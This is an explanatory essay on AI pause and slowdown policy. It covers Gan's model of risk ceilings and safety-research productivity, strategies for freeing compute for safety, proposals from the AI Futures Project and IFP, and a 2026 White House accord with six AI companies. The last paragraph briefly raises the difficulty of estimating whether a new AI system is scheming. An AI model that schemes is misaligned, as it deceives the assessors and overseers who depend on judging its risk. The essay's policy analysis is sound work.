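In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak acknowledges that society's lack of preparation may be the best argument for a pause, but he doesn't think a pause is feasible and isn't confident that governments would use the time wisely.

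Extra time is also worth little if safety research isn't productive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows this with a model based on the AI Futures Project's estimates, which sets a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe. The most advanced system in the model would carry about 57 times that risk, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. This would take about 17 months even if all compute went to safety, but the model allows at most one year of delay.

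Development takes 18 months at full speed, so 30 months are available with the delay. Gan calculates that a company can meet both conditions only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the model assumes. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms.

Waiting can free compute for safety. If a company's compute quadruples in a year, research that would have taken half of it at the start takes only an eighth a year later. The company can then follow its original plan one year late and use the freed compute for safety. In Gan's scenario, a version of this strategy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, provided safety research is productive enough to meet both conditions. These figures depend on judgments about the danger and on an untested model of safety research, so they are not a forecast. Waiting also keeps existing models in use for longer, and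 they carry some risk of their own.

The AI Futures Project says a fixed limit on compute for capability research would provide most of its extra time while systems were still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. The think tank IFP proposes that governments first decide which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what point. If companies passed that point, governments would encourage them to shift people and compute towards safer automation or wider use of existing AI.

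American policy still relies partly on voluntary measures. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Audits could help a government enforce a slowdown, but someone would still have to decide when a slowdown was needed.

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term policy would have independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government could require that risk to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. A company with safer methods could move faster, which would reward progress in safety directly. But the policy depends heavily on assessors knowing how likely a new system is to be scheming, and people who see checking as the main limit doubt that anyone can yet estimate this reliably.
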